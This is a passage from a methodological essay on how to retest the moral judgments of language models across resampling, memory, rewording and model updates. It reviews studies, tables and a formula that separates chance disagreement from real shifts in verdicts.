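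On the other hand, people who use a chat product talk to a model that has memory. Geng and colleagues are concerned about a user who notices an assistant's moral stance shifting over many sessions. A test that removes the accumulated text cannot detect that shift. Human respondents also bring their memories to a retest, and nobody treats those memories as foreign to the person, even when they distort the measurement. For a similar reason, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* compares models with people in the continuing conversation, the only format for which it has human data.

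Which view is right depends on whether the respondent is the model or the product as one user experiences it. Measurements taken with memory on can be correct for each user but misleading about the model. Suppose again that a model says yes to the trolley question 80% of the time in fresh sessions, and that a memory feature makes it always repeat its first answer to each user. No user sees the verdict change, but the model is still inconsistent across users, and two users chosen at random will get different answers 32% of the time.

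A company that tested the product on a single account would report perfect consistency. That might satisfy someone who wants a predictable assistant, but not a hospital that wants two doctors to receive the same advice. A researcher studying the product therefore needs many accounts with realistic histories, and should ask each question with memory on and off. Comparing the two conditions shows how memory changes the answers, and comparing accounts shows whether the product gives different users the same moral verdict.

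## Rewording the question

When a researcher resamples a model, opens a fresh session or leaves the first answer in the context, the question stays the same. A researcher can also change the words but keep the meaning, for example by asking whether turning the trolley is "permissible" instead of "acceptable". Researchers who study moral consistency in language models often do this, but it isn't obvious that asking a reworded question counts as a retest.

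The case against counting a reworded question as a retest starts from how psychologists test people. They repeat the wording so that a different answer must come from the respondent or the occasion. Suppose a woman says yes to the trolley question one Monday, then reads a new version the following Monday and says no. The new wording could have caused the change, and her two answers alone cannot show whether it did. Such a version is a parallel form. Treating it as a retest would also be unfair to the respondent, who could be judged inconsistent because a careless paraphrase changed the question slightly.

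However, an identical prompt controls a model's input far more tightly than an identical text controls a person's. The woman never reads the dilemma in quite the same way twice. She may linger over the five workers one Monday and over the one worker the next, so a retest in the same words also checks whether her verdict survives small differences in how she takes in the question. A model receives exactly the same tokens each time and, apart from rounding, computes the same probabilities. A program that stored a verdict for one exact string of characters would pass every identical retest, and only a reworded question would reveal that its verdict had nothing to do with the trolley.

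This argument shows that researchers need to reword questions, but not that rewording is a retest. A person's readings differ at random, and the differences tend to average out, but a wording has the same effect every time it appears. If a model tends to answer yes to "acceptable" and no to "permissible", it will do so in every session. Retests miss this wording-specific error because they repeat the same wording, while parallel forms expose it. A reworded prompt is therefore a parallel form, effectively given on the same day, since a fixed snapshot of a model doesn't change from one day to the next.

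### When two wordings ask the same question

Two wordings of a moral question have to be equivalent in what they ask. The definition of parallel forms in classical test theory is too strict for this purpose. It requires every respondent to have the same true score on both forms, with equally large errors. That would disqualify any pair of wordings that people or models systematically answer differently, and those are the pairs that reveal wording-specific error.

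Two wordings of a moral question are equivalent if no difference between them could justify different answers. They must state the same morally relevant facts, ask for the same kind of judgment about the same act by the same agent, and offer answers that correspond one to one. If a model's verdict changes between equivalent wordings, the change is an error. If a reasonable person could cite the difference in wording as a reason to answer differently, a changed verdict may be a correct response to a different question.

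| Change | Example | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | "Your answer:" becomes "Your answer?" | Yes |
| Option labels | "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | Yes |
| Close synonym | "acceptable" becomes "permissible" | Usually |
| Related moral term | "wrong" becomes "blameworthy" | No |
| Active to passive voice | "He kills the worker" becomes "The worker is killed by him" | Yes, if "by him" stays |
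| Third to first person | "May a bystander turn the trolley?" becomes "May I turn the trolley?" | Disputed |
| Irrelevant detail | The lone worker wears a blue jacket | Yes |
| Relevant detail | The lone worker is the bystander's brother | No |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the question, since adding one word ("brother") can do so and a complete rewrite may not. Synonyms need particular care. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave online participants 15 moral stories and one of four adjectives for judging the acts in them. People were more apt to judge an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This difference can be reasonable, because someone who does wrong through innocent ignorance may deserve no blame. *It's not right but it's permitted*, another study of wording in moral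 dilemmas, cites evidence that highly emotional language also has a subtle but significant effect on how wrong people think an action is.

Putting a question in the passive voice preserves its meaning only if the sentence still names the agent. "The worker is killed" leaves open whether the bystander killed him or failed to prevent his death, and many people think that difference matters.

A change of person is harder to classify. In experiments, people have rated turning the trolley as less permissible when they imagine doing it themselves than when a stranger does it. If morality applies equally to everyone in the same situation, this difference is an error, but some philosophers hold that a person has special reasons not to kill someone herself. When the question is put to a language model, "Would you turn it?" can also change the agent from a human to a machine. A model could answer,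 without contradicting itself, that a bystander may turn the trolley but an AI system should leave the decision to people. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of dilemmas from Reddit, sensibly separates changes of viewpoint from surface changes and from changes to the instructions.

When a question is reversed, the answer should reverse too, so "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it unacceptable?" should get opposite answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models on similar reversals in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situations were logically the same. Answering "no" to both versions of such a question is a contradiction. But someone who answers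 "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may be neutral, so a researcher using that pair has to allow for neutrality before counting an error.

### How people respond to different wordings

People's moral verdicts also vary between equivalent wordings. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on valence framing, which presents the same thing in a positive or a negative light, such as lives saved or lives lost. Average moral judgments differed by 0.50 standard deviations between people who read different versions. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, reduced the difference to 0.22. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise in ethics did not appear to reduce framing or order effects on the types of dilemma they tested.

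The format of the question can have a similar effect. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people. When participants judged two acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many others as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the acts side by side, they rated the indirect killing as worse. A model whose judgment reverses between separate ratings and a comparison is therefore behaving as these participants did.

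Most of this evidence comes from between-subject experiments, in which each person sees only one version. Such an experiment can show that wording matters, but not how many people would change their answer. Suppose 60% of one group says yes to the first version and 50% of another group says yes to the second. If everyone had answered both, anywhere from 10% to 90% could have changed their answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

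Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, object to earlier research on moral framing, arguing that between-subject designs alone cannot accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgments or settle whether it makes them unreliable. They therefore tested four kinds of framing effect by giving the same people different framings. They conclude that the results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable.

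Giving the same people both versions of a question is the closest human counterpart to rewording a question for a single model. In both cases, a researcher who counts every changed answer as an effect of framing may include answers that would have changed anyway. In the three-round dilemma study, people reversed 14% of their judgments after a week even though only the characters' names had changed. A framing study with a week between versions would have to find a higher rate than that before attributing reversals to the framing. Asking both versions in one sitting shortens the interval, but people then remember the first version better, and those who notice the similarity may adjust their second answer to match the first.

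### Labels, order and punctuation

Changing the labels, order or punctuation alters a question less than other rewordings do, but some models still change many of their answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) began by repeating an earlier study based on the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars with failed brakes. In each prompt, the model has to choose between two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", that differ in who dies and who is spared.

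The earlier study drew conclusions about models' preferences, such as a preference for saving more people or for saving humans over pets. But several features of its scenarios appeared about three times as often under one label as under the other, so a model that always chose "Case 1" would seem to have moral preferences. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the apparent preferences of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, reversed.

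They then generated balanced scenarios and compared the answers to the original prompt with those to altered versions. The table shows the share of answers that changed for four open models. Every row except the first and last uses the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2".

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels became "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
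| The two labels swapped places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two outcomes swapped places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars separated the sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" replaced the instruction | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "better for you" replaced "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| Same answer to all 16 versions | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

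Random guessing between two options would change 50% of the answers, so a rate well above that shows a systematic preference. Mistral 7B changed 78% of its choices when the outcomes swapped places, but only 10% when the labels did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a particular label. If the percentages count changes in the chosen outcome, a preference for a particular position fits better, because a model that always picks the last outcome would change its choice when the outcomes swap places but not when only the labels do.

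Two of the alterations change more than the surface wording. "Better for you" could mean better for the model's own interests rather than better for autonomous driving. "Can you respond with one word only?" replaces an instruction with what is literally a yes-or-no question. Oh and Demberg discarded answers that named neither option, but the new sentence could still affect which option a model chose. Lin cites this result as evidence that the models' moral reasoning was as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. The double bars are fairer evidence for that conclusion because they change nothing a reader could take as meaningful.

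Even the figures for the double bars may be due largely to chance. Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, and they compared each altered prompt with the original but did not compare repeated runs of the original. At this top-p setting, a model always chooses an option that has a probability of at least 90%, but chance still affects its answer when neither option is that likely. If Llama 3.1 70B split 70–30 on a quarter of the scenarios and gave the same answer every time on the rest, repeating the identical prompt would change 10.5% of its answers, nearly as many as the 11% that changed with the double bars. Chance is much less likely to explain the 37% that changed when the labels swapped places under the same sampling settings.

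The instability also depended on how hard the choice was. When the researchers replaced the dilemmas with a choice between killing people and sparing them, accuracy was high across the prompts. The models could evidently follow the instructions, so misunderstanding the format cannot explain all the changes in their answers to the dilemmas. All the models in the table are small or old by current standards.

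Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, made similar changes to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and gave them to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. For morality they used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Rehren had examined in people. When "Your answer:" was changed to "Your answer?", most models kept at least three quarters of their answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about what random choice among five or six options would produce, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire.

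### Full paraphrases

A full paraphrase tests more than a change of label or punctuation, because the model has to recognise the same content in different sentences. The researcher then has to check that the content is the same. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) automated both the paraphrasing and the check for 10,000 moral questions in *SaGE*. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the researchers kept those that scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure that rewards similar meaning expressed in different words. They acknowledge that people did not fully review the results.

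Eleven models answered the paraphrased questions. For each answer, a language model wrote a "rule of thumb", a general principle such as "You should keep your promises" that the answer seemed to follow. Software then compared the rules for each question and combined their similarities into a score called Semantic Graph Entropy, or SaGE, with higher values meant to show more consistency. Llama 2 13B scored highest, at 0.575, and GPT-4 scored 0.438. When the researchers applied the score directly to the answers instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first with 0.681 and GPT-4 second with 0.641.

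These scores measure how similar the texts are, not how often the verdict changed. Two answers that reach the same verdict can score low because they give different reasons or repeat different words from the two versions of the question. Entropy adds little here, because it measures how evenly the similarities are spread. It is highest both when all the answers agree and when they all differ to the same degree, so the score depends mainly on average similarity. The score's correlation with human judgments of whether answers meant the same was 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules, only slightly better than the 0.52 and 0.53 of an existing similarity measure.

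For each of 500 questions, Bonagiri and colleagues asked the same question five times and also asked five paraphrases once each, at different temperatures. Higher temperatures reduced consistency between answers to the identical question but hardly changed consistency across paraphrases. The researchers infer that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and does not depend on temperature, which goes too far because a similarity score can miss changes in the verdict. But lowering the temperature does not remove the effect of wording, so a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may still answer a paraphrase differently.

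In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) tested 24 models on 70 ethical stories, varying the context and framing. They sent 25,200 queries, an average of 15 per story for each model. Larger models were generally more consistent. In the SaGE results, consistency had also risen with size within one family of models, though GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4.

Jung and colleagues took more care over their paraphrases. GPT-5 reworded each questionnaire item, two researchers adjusted the result by hand, and 150 Americans answered both versions. A model passed if the share of its answers that stayed the same was not an outlier among the human shares. Most models passed on all three questionnaires. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B fell below the human range in all five runs. Llama 3.1 8B did so in three runs, and Centaur, a model trained on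 data from psychological experiments, did so in one.

The pass mark was lenient. A model failed only if it was an outlier, meaning that its consistency was more than one and a half times the interquartile range below the human participants' lower quartile. If the middle half of the participants had kept between 60% and 80% of their answers, a model could have kept only 30% and still passed. However, the participants took both versions in one session, and the researchers warn that participants may have remembered their earlier answers. That would have made people look more consistent and the test harder for the models. Neither the people nor the models had to answer the identical item twice for this comparison. The five runs show how much the consistency figures vary, but not how many answers would have changed without any rewording.

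In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested newer systems with and without reasoning. Twenty of the 100 scenarios formed ten pairs, each with the same dilemma in two wordings. The table shows the number of pairs in which each model gave both wordings the same yes-or-no verdict.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
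| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 |

These models look far more robust than those in the Moral Machine experiment, but ten pairs are too few to show how robust they are. A model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still give matching verdicts on all ten about 6% of the time. The drop from ten to nine with reasoning reflects a single pair, so it gives no reason to think that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to wording. Madur wrote the pairs alone, and no independent panel checked that they were equivalent or representative. If most were easy cases, almost any rewording would have left the verdict unchanged. All five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios when they answered without reasoning, which suggests easy cases were common.

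Madur collected three answers to every prompt. The three verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. If yes-or-no answers are drawn independently, two draws disagree two thirds as often as three draws vary, so resampling alone made two answers disagree at most about 5% of the time. At that rate, comparing single answers across ten pairs would produce at least one chance disagreement 40% of the time. Comparing majority verdicts would lower that figure. The one changed pair in most cells of the table could therefore be due to either the rewording or ordinary variation between draws.

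### Telling wording from chance

Rewording a question adds wording-specific error. At any temperature above zero, the disagreement rate between two wordings also includes random response error, because each wording gets a new draw. Suppose one model says yes 93% of the time to either version of a dilemma. Its answers to the two versions will differ 13% of the time, although the wording has no effect. Another model always says yes to the first version and says yes to the second 87% of the time. Its answers also differ 13% of the time, but the wording causes every change. Distinguishing these models requires repeated answers to each version. Subtracting the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them then leaves the part that the wording added.

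Setting the temperature to zero gives each version of the question one fixed answer, apart from small rounding effects. A single run of each version can then show whether the wording changes the answer, but not how large the effect is. If a new wording moves the probability of a yes from 51% to 49%, the model's one-word answer changes from yes to no. If it moves the probability from 95% to 55%, the answer stays yes. A researcher would report instability only in the first case, although the wording had twenty times as large an effect in the second.

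A researcher with a limited number of calls therefore has to decide how to divide them between wordings and repetitions. Let the probability of a yes average 0.80 over all equivalent wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between them. The standard error of the estimated average from k wordings with n answers each is

√(0.0225/k + 0.1375/(k × n)),

where 0.0225 is the variance between wordings and 0.1375 is the average variance of the answers to any one wording. With twenty calls, one wording repeated twenty times gives a standard error of 0.17. Twenty wordings asked once each give 0.09, but cannot separate wording from chance. Ten wordings asked twice each give 0.10 and can separate them, at almost no cost in precision.

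## Asking a newer version of the model

Suppose somebody asks a chat service the trolley question in March and again in October, after the company has replaced the model behind it. The wording is the same and the second conversation contains nothing from the first, but a different set of weights produces the second answer. A retest needs the same respondent, and it isn't clear that both answers come from the same one.

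### How developers replace models

Many developers identify a fixed model snapshot by a date. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and o3-mini-2025-01-31. The weights behind such a name should stay fixed, as with Anthropic's model identifiers, though the software around them may change.

Other names point to whichever snapshot the company currently offers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name alone doesn't establish whether both tests used the same weights. Lin considers unannounced updates a greater threat to reproducibility than rounding differences or changes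 in a provider's hardware and software.

Companies also retire old snapshots. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, approved of sacrificing one person to save five more often than GPT-4o did. Himmelreich repeated the experiment after OpenAI had withdrawn o1-mini, and so used o3-mini as its closest successor. Once a company has retired a model, outsiders can no longer get more answers from it or try a better wording, unless the model is open and they have kept a copy of the weights.

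### What could remain the same respondent

An update changes a model's weights, so if the weights are the respondent, every new version is a different respondent, and a changed verdict is never a change of mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on which part of a language model system could have a mind, points out that models in the abstract do not change over time, whereas a running copy changes during a conversation. Identifying the respondent by its weights is a clear criterion, but it treats a small correction to last month's weights as just as much a replacement as a model trained from scratch. The same weights also do not guarantee a coherent respondent, since the paper notes that one model behaves very differently in different contexts.

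A shared name is a poor reason to call two versions of a model the same respondent. Companies often keep a product name after an update, but they can put entirely new weights behind an old name or give slightly adjusted weights a new one. Behaviour under one name can also differ on the same day. When Madur switched reasoning on, the majority verdict of three answers changed on 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5, and 1% for the Claude and Gemini models. If a company changes the default reasoning setting along with the weights, a comparison of versions under one name measures both changes together.

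The service a user relies on more plausibly persists from one version to the next. It includes the weights, the system prompt, the memory feature and the filters around them, and the company can replace any of these while the user's account, history and reasons for using the service stay the same. If the service is the respondent, then asking a new version means asking the same respondent at a later time.

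Recent philosophical work offers some support for looking beyond the weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and that neither abstract models nor pieces of hardware fit the description as well. Chalmers considers several candidates, which *Where is the Mind?* reviews:

- the model itself;
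- a physical instance, which is a copy running on particular hardware;
- a virtual instance, which is a running copy that can move between machines;
- a thread, which is a conversation with its accumulated memory.

A conversation can continue when the model behind it changes. This already happens when a service sends some of the messages to a standard model and others to a reasoning model.

If the conversation thread is the respondent, a user who repeats the trolley question in the same thread after an update would be asking the same respondent, now with new weights. Starting a fresh session would bring in a different respondent even if the weights had not changed, so the usual method of retesting a model, which uses a fresh session, would compare two respondents.

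*Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance over the thread. As a model runs, its attention mechanism, which lets it use earlier tokens, carries forward richer information than the transcript contains. A new version that continues an old conversation has to recompute this information from the text, which weakens its link to the old version. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these interactions and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. But the mechanics matter for a retest because they determine what can pass from the first answer to the second.

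The last candidate is the character that a developer trains a model to have, such as a helpful and honest assistant. Different weights could produce the same character, as different actors can play one role. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chalmers considers using persona to decide what counts as the same AI but does not favour it. In practice, a developer who aims for the same character may get a different one after changing the data or algorithms used in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) studies how models learn values during this stage and offers its findings as guidance for choosing both.

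Retesting a newer version can also become circular. If a model's character is defined partly by its moral verdicts, a changed verdict is evidence of a different character, and no retest could show that the same respondent had changed its view. A researcher can avoid this by identifying the character through something other than the questions under test, such as a description the developer published beforehand. A new version then counts as the same respondent if the researcher can show that it fits that description.

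A newer model's answer to whether it is the same respondent as the older one is not evidence if a developer can train it to answer either way. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines five ideas of itself that a model can learn from training. In one, the model is its weights, which would make the newer version a different respondent. In another, it is its whole family, including successors, which would make the newer version the same respondent.

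### Three human comparisons

Suppose a woman answered yes to the trolley question, and a researcher asks her again five years later. If she now says no, the difference could be error, or it could be true change, since her present view developed from the earlier one, which she may have defended, doubted and revised. A new version of a model resembles her most closely when the developer has continued training the old weights, because the old verdict was then the starting point for the new one. The resemblance is weak when the developer has trained new weights from scratch. The version number alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

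If this comparison applies, the human benchmark should come from people retested after years, like some of those in Rehren's data, rather than after a week.

Suppose a hospital's ethics adviser approves a request in March and then retires, and her successor rejects an identical request in October. Neither has made a mistake or changed her mind, so this is disagreement between two respondents. Patients can still complain, because they consulted the office, and the office treated identical requests differently. An update to a commercial service is usually most like this case. Users know that the service continues, but they rarely know how the company produced the new weights.

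Versions of a model that a developer trains to have the same character can be compared to two pupils of one teacher. If the pupils disagree about the trolley problem, they are two respondents with different answers, and the difference is not measurement error in either of them. It may be a failure of teaching, if the teacher meant both to learn the same principle.

The comparison with an office helps explain why Lin finds no parallel in classical psychometrics for stability across versions. Test theory has methods for retesting one person and for comparing different people, but it does not normally cover a respondent who is replaced between tests by another with the same name.

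Lin's advice treats versions in both ways. In one passage, Lin treats a comparison of versions as a test of reliability and stability, like a comparison of wordings. In another, Lin warns that researchers may first need to establish measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the attribute in the same way for each version. Psychologists require the same when they compare groups of people. The first approach suits a company that wants to know whether its text classifier still works after an update, but someone who claims that a new version cares more about fairness than the old one needs to establish measurement invariance.

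Measurement invariance can fail simply because two versions of a model use the rating scale differently. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) puts moral dilemmas to older and newer models. The most common rating was at an end of the scale on 63% of dilemmas for GPT-5.4 and 62% for Qwen-3.7-Max. If an older version had avoided the ends of the scale, its ratings could differ from its successor's on most dilemmas even if both approved of the same acts.

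### The same moral questions across versions

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. According to Kaplan, they also asked the same version again and found that its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Readers need this baseline to tell how much of the difference between two versions would have appeared without an update.

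Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Most models judged 50,000 scenarios, but many of the newer ones judged 10,000. They estimated how strongly each attribute of the people involved affected the models' choices. The table shows the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. A value of 0.7 means a model spared a group 70 percentage points more often when it consisted of pedestrians rather than passengers, and a negative value means the model favoured passengers. The human value is 0.1.

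| Update | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 001 to 002 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to 1.5 Pro | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash had opposite preferences despite sharing a product name. The two Claude lines moved in opposite directions, even though they came from the same developer. This is evidence against using a shared developer or family name to predict moral verdicts. GPT-4's preferences stayed nearly the same from March 2023 to January 2024, while GPT-3.5's preference for sparing people who obeyed the law fell from 0.7 in March 2023 to about zero in later versions.

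Sampling error cannot explain the reversals. Even if only 2,000 of a model's scenarios set pedestrians against passengers, the standard error of the change would be about 0.03. GPT-4's steady results also suggest that the procedure did not create large differences on its own.

A more plausible alternative explanation is that the updates changed how the models respond to labels. The models had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the scenarios may share the threefold imbalance between labels that Oh and Demberg found in an earlier study. With that imbalance, a model that always chose the same label would score 0.5 or −0.5 on a feature it ignored. If an update made it always choose the other label, the score would move by 1.0, which is enough to explain either Claude reversal but not the whole change in Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding more scenarios would not remove this error. All these models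 date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the changes are weak evidence about current updates.

Part of Himmelreich's more recent experiment compares a model with its successor. Pfeffer and colleagues had asked o1-mini whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, naming the dilemma without describing it. The model refused to answer 33.1% of the time. In March 2026, o3-mini refused the same prompt 89% of the time. With 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so the increase is much larger than resampling noise.

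The difference concerns refusals, however, and other wordings gave a very different picture of o3-mini. Himmelreich collected 100 answers to each.

| Wording of the footbridge question for o3-mini | Approved of pushing | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 2% | 52% |
| Full description of the scenario | 71% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 53% | 0% |

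When given a full description, o1-mini's successor approved of sacrificing one person for five in most answers. A researcher who used only the original prompt might conclude that the successor was more reluctant to judge than o1-mini, or even less willing to make the sacrifice. Nobody outside OpenAI can now find out whether o1-mini would also have approved if given the full description.

Himmelreich also found a large change in a model that had supposedly stayed the same. On the original trolley prompt, one GPT-4o snapshot answered yes 30.3% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time on March 14. The second figure comes from only 100 answers, but the 16-point drop is more than four times its standard error. Most of the variation came from replies without a clear yes or no, which made up between 49% and 69% of the total. Himmelreich suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters or other software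 around the weights. He advises researchers to record the system fingerprint, a field in OpenAI's interface that identifies the configuration behind each answer. If OpenAI had replaced the snapshot on March 10, a researcher could easily have blamed the new weights for the whole drop.

For comparison, when Huang repeated prompts to unchanged Claude snapshots, the models' average moral position changed by at most 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang recommends that anyone who combines answers from different dates should first repeat some of the earlier questions and report how much the answers changed.

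Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan notes that neither Naser's study nor the ChatGPT-5 test reports how small a change it could detect. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with one another and with a representative sample of people. The models relied on different moral foundations, and the differences grew with capability. This is some reason to doubt that newer versions are converging on one view, although Kirgis did not track successive versions of the same model.

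### Separating an update from noise

Kaplan proposes that a researcher first run a null test, comparing two independent samples from the same version, which should show no difference, and then put the same questions to the older and newer versions. Kaplan used 30 questions, each worded six ways, for each disposition, such as whether a model declines power or resources it does not need. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be similar, so the analysis treats the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. This design could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and of 6 to 11 points in less consistent models.

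In the comparisons on that disposition, the models' own randomness accounted for 73–96% of the variability and the AI scorer for 2–16%, so adding questions would improve the measurement more than using a better scorer would. Even so, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer 2.8 points less often on a later server instance than on the first, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. When Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, the gap shrank to 0.3 points.

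Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice to create versions with a known difference. In one version, three quarters of the advice was subtly harmful, and in another, all of it was correct. With reasoning switched on, the first version declined unneeded power or resources 1.2 points less often than the second, which is indistinguishable from no change. With reasoning switched off, the gap between the same two versions was 30.4 points. A researcher could therefore correctly report either no detectable change or a large one, depending on which setting they tested.

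An average over many topics can also hide a change. In an earlier trial, Kaplan compared the unmodified model with a version trained entirely on harmful advice. The average across seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for declining unneeded power or resources fell by about 18. The average score on a moral questionnaire could hide a change in the same way if the new version became stricter about lying and more permissive about killing. Kaplan trained two small open models for the study and did not test a company's ordinary updates or classic moral dilemmas, so the 3-point figure may not apply to them.

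### Stability or replacement

Suppose the old version of a model answers yes to the trolley question 90% of the time and the new version answers yes 10% of the time. Two answers from the same version disagree 18% of the time, but one answer from each version will disagree 82% of the time. Reporting 82% as the model's instability would be wrong for both versions, since each usually gives the same answer when asked again. But a user who asks the service once before the update and once after has an 82% chance of getting different answers.

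Comparing versions therefore measures stability when the respondent is the service. The researcher should test the service as users receive it, including its default reasoning setting and system prompt, and should follow it through several updates, because one update doesn't reliably predict the next, as the contrast between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash shows. Whether a change counts as error depends on what the company intended. A new verdict on the trolley problem is an unwanted side effect if the company meant only to make the service faster, but it is a revision of what the service recommends if the company trained the model to weigh rights more heavily.

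If each version of a model counts as a separate respondent, comparing the old version with the new one shows what would change if one replaced the other. A hospital deciding whether to switch needs to know which questions the two answer differently, and should test them side by side before the company retires the old one. This comparison doesn't measure how reliable either version is. Further training that starts from the old weights is the closest thing to true change in a model, but even then a researcher needs repeated answers from before and after the training to show that the verdict changed.

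## How the choice of retest changes the reported instability

Suppose a model answers "permissible" to the trolley question 90% of the time in the original wording and 60% of the time in a paraphrase. An updated version of the model answers "permissible" to the original wording 20% of the time. The table shows how often a second answer would differ from the first model's answer to the original wording. One column compares single answers drawn at random, and the other compares the most likely answers, which a researcher would record at a temperature of zero if the model replied in one word.

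| How the question is asked again | Single draws | Most likely answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18% | 0% |
| Fresh session on another day, same snapshot | 18% | 0% |
| First answer remembered and repeated four times in five | 3.6% | 0% |
| Rewording | 42% | 0% |
| Newer version | 74% | 100% |

With single draws, a researcher could correctly report instability of either 3.6% or 74%. Recording only the most likely answer hides the fall from 90% to 60% and makes the fall to 20% look like a total reversal. Taking the majority verdict of three draws has a weaker version of the same effect, with disagreement rates of 5% for resampling, 36% for rewording and 87% for the newer version.

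### Separating noise from a shift

The 42% for rewording includes ordinary variation between draws. The formula for answers from two different days also works for two wordings or versions, and a short derivation shows why. Let p1 be the probability of "permissible" under one condition and p2 the probability under another. Two answers, one from each condition, disagree with probability

D = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) = p1 + p2 − 2p1p2.

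Resampling within the conditions gives disagreement rates of 2p1(1 − p1) and 2p2(1 − p2). Their mean is

p1 + p2 − p1² − p2².

Subtracting this mean from D leaves p1² − 2p1p2 + p2², which is (p1 − p2)². Therefore

D = mean of the two resampling rates + (p1 − p2)².

The mean is the disagreement that chance would produce even if changing the condition did not affect the probabilities. The squared term is zero when the probabilities are equal, so it measures a real shift.

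| Comparison | Mean resampling rate | Squared shift | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording and paraphrase | (18% + 48%)/2 = 33% | 0.3² = 9% | 42% |
| Older and newer version | (18% + 32%)/2 = 25% | 0.7² = 49% | 74% |

Most of the disagreement between wordings is noise, while two thirds of the disagreement between versions comes from the shift.

A researcher needs to measure how often resampled answers disagree under both wordings. Here the rate is 18% for the original and 48% for the paraphrase, on which the model is closer to evenly split. Answers to the two different wordings disagree 42% of the time. Subtracting the average resampling rate of 33% leaves 9 points, while subtracting only the original's 18% leaves 24. If the researcher used only the paraphrase's 48% as the baseline, the disagreement between wordings would fall below it, even though the change in wording moved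 the probability of an answer by 30 percentage points.

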